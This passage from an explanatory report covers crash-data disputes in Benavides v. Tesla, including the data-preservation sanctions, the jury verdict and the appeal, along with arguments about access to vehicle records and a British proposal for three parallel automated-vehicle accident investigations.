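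The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the evidence and trying to destroy it, and asked the judge to rule for them on the whole case, or at least on whether Autopilot was defective. Tesla called its failure an honest mistake or, at worst, negligence. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent. She described the failure as negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. She noted that the plaintiffs had received the data more than three months before the trial, so the delay had not prevented their experts from using it.

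According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. This might fit the court's finding if the person had removed the index entry but not the underlying files. The judge did not find that anyone had deliberately tried to destroy evidence.

The hacker used the snapshot to make a video, which showed that the car had detected a parked vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had planned a path through the vehicle. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

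The plaintiffs also said that separate log data would show the radar detecting the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet. The difference matters to the argument about a warning. At 62 mph, the car would have taken 1.9 seconds to cover 170 feet and 3.8 seconds to cover 350 feet. If McGee had needed 1.5 seconds to respond to a warning and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, he would still have hit the vehicle at about 56 mph after a warning at 170 feet, but could have stopped after one at 350 feet. This does not show that the car should have warned him at 350 feet, because the radar could have detected the vehicle before the software recognised it as an obstacle.

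In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and liable for $243 million, including punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict and called the dispute over the data irrelevant. An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told the Washington Post that the dispute had probably influenced the jury considerably, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the other evidence.

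Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the regional federal appeals court. In July, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

### Reasons for keeping records private

Tesla said its freeway redactions protected confidential business information. Some crash descriptions could help a competitor understand how the software works, but this is a weak reason for hiding a version number. A manufacturer can also share confidential data with investigators, who can examine them without publishing them. Courts can also restrict access, and Judge Bloom originally issued her sanctions order under seal.

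Privacy is a stronger reason for limiting publication, since driving records can include faces, routes and passengers' behaviour. An anonymous commenter on the US recorder rule asked NHTSA to clearly limit third-party access. Such limits could still allow access by the vehicle's owner, an injured person's expert and a safety investigator.

Security is also a reason for some restrictions on access. The IEEE group warned that someone could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the data. It proposed encrypted digital keys that would limit access to the owner and people with a legal right to the data. This would protect the evidence without making the manufacturer the only party able to read it, as long as investigators did not have to rely on the manufacturer for the keys. Greentheonly told the Washington Post that Tesla has since tightened its controls so much that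 he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

Manufacturers can also reasonably worry that outsiders will misread their data. The Volvo in the Tempe crash recorded a departure from the road that never happened, and investigators needed other evidence to recognise the error. But a manufacturer can reduce this risk by explaining its data. In *Benavides*, one court order required Tesla to download, interpret and produce crash data in a usable format. Tesla said an earlier oral instruction had covered log data and a glossary. Investigators also need to be able to test the manufacturer's interpretation, because the manufacturer may be liable for the crash.

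### A British proposal for three investigations

In Britain, *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022), a report TRL prepared for the Department for Transport, proposed a way to divide this work. It concentrates on vehicles that travel at up to 20 mph with no operator on board, but Arnold and Perren expected its principles to apply to automated vehicles in general.

They proposed three investigations, which could run in parallel. The police would look for offences by people, such as the driver of another car. A regulator would check whether the automated vehicle had met the safety claims on which its approval was based, and could order corrections or impose penalties. An independent authority would look for causes and recommend improvements without assigning blame, as Britain's air, rail and marine accident investigators do.

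In the shuttle accident, the police might consider the cyclist's failure to stop, while the regulator might check whether the operator had promised that the shuttle could handle such behaviour. The independent authority could ask why the forecast was wrong and whether other companies' vehicles had the same weakness. The three bodies might need the same onboard data, so Arnold and Perren emphasise that they need to agree on responsibilities and avoid duplicating work.

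The framework covers near misses and traffic violations as well as collisions. Investigators could therefore study a bad forecast before it injured anyone, but only if somebody detected and reported the event. An ordinary crash recorder usually saves no data when there is no collision.

Arnold and Perren expect the manufacturer, with support from the operator, to do much of the work of finding the causes in the regulator's investigation. This is a weakness because the manufacturer, though it knows the software best, has an interest in the result. The independent authority would provide a check if it could collect evidence itself and employ people able to interpret it. Arnold and Perren recommend both, and want the authority to investigate collisions directly at first, then do more analysis of patterns across many cases as data accumulate.

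The British government announced a Road Safety Investigation Branch in June 2022, but planned for it to concentrate on such patterns and do little work at crash sites. Arnold and Perren thought an independent authority was necessary, whether or not the new branch took on that role. The Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 later provided for inspectors who investigate without assigning blame.

Arnold and Perren also want investigators' findings to reach other manufacturers, operators and regulators. A company can change the behaviour of its whole fleet with one software update, and needs to understand an accident well enough to choose the right change. Updates can also introduce new faults, so they recommend that regulators keep monitoring vehicles after each one.
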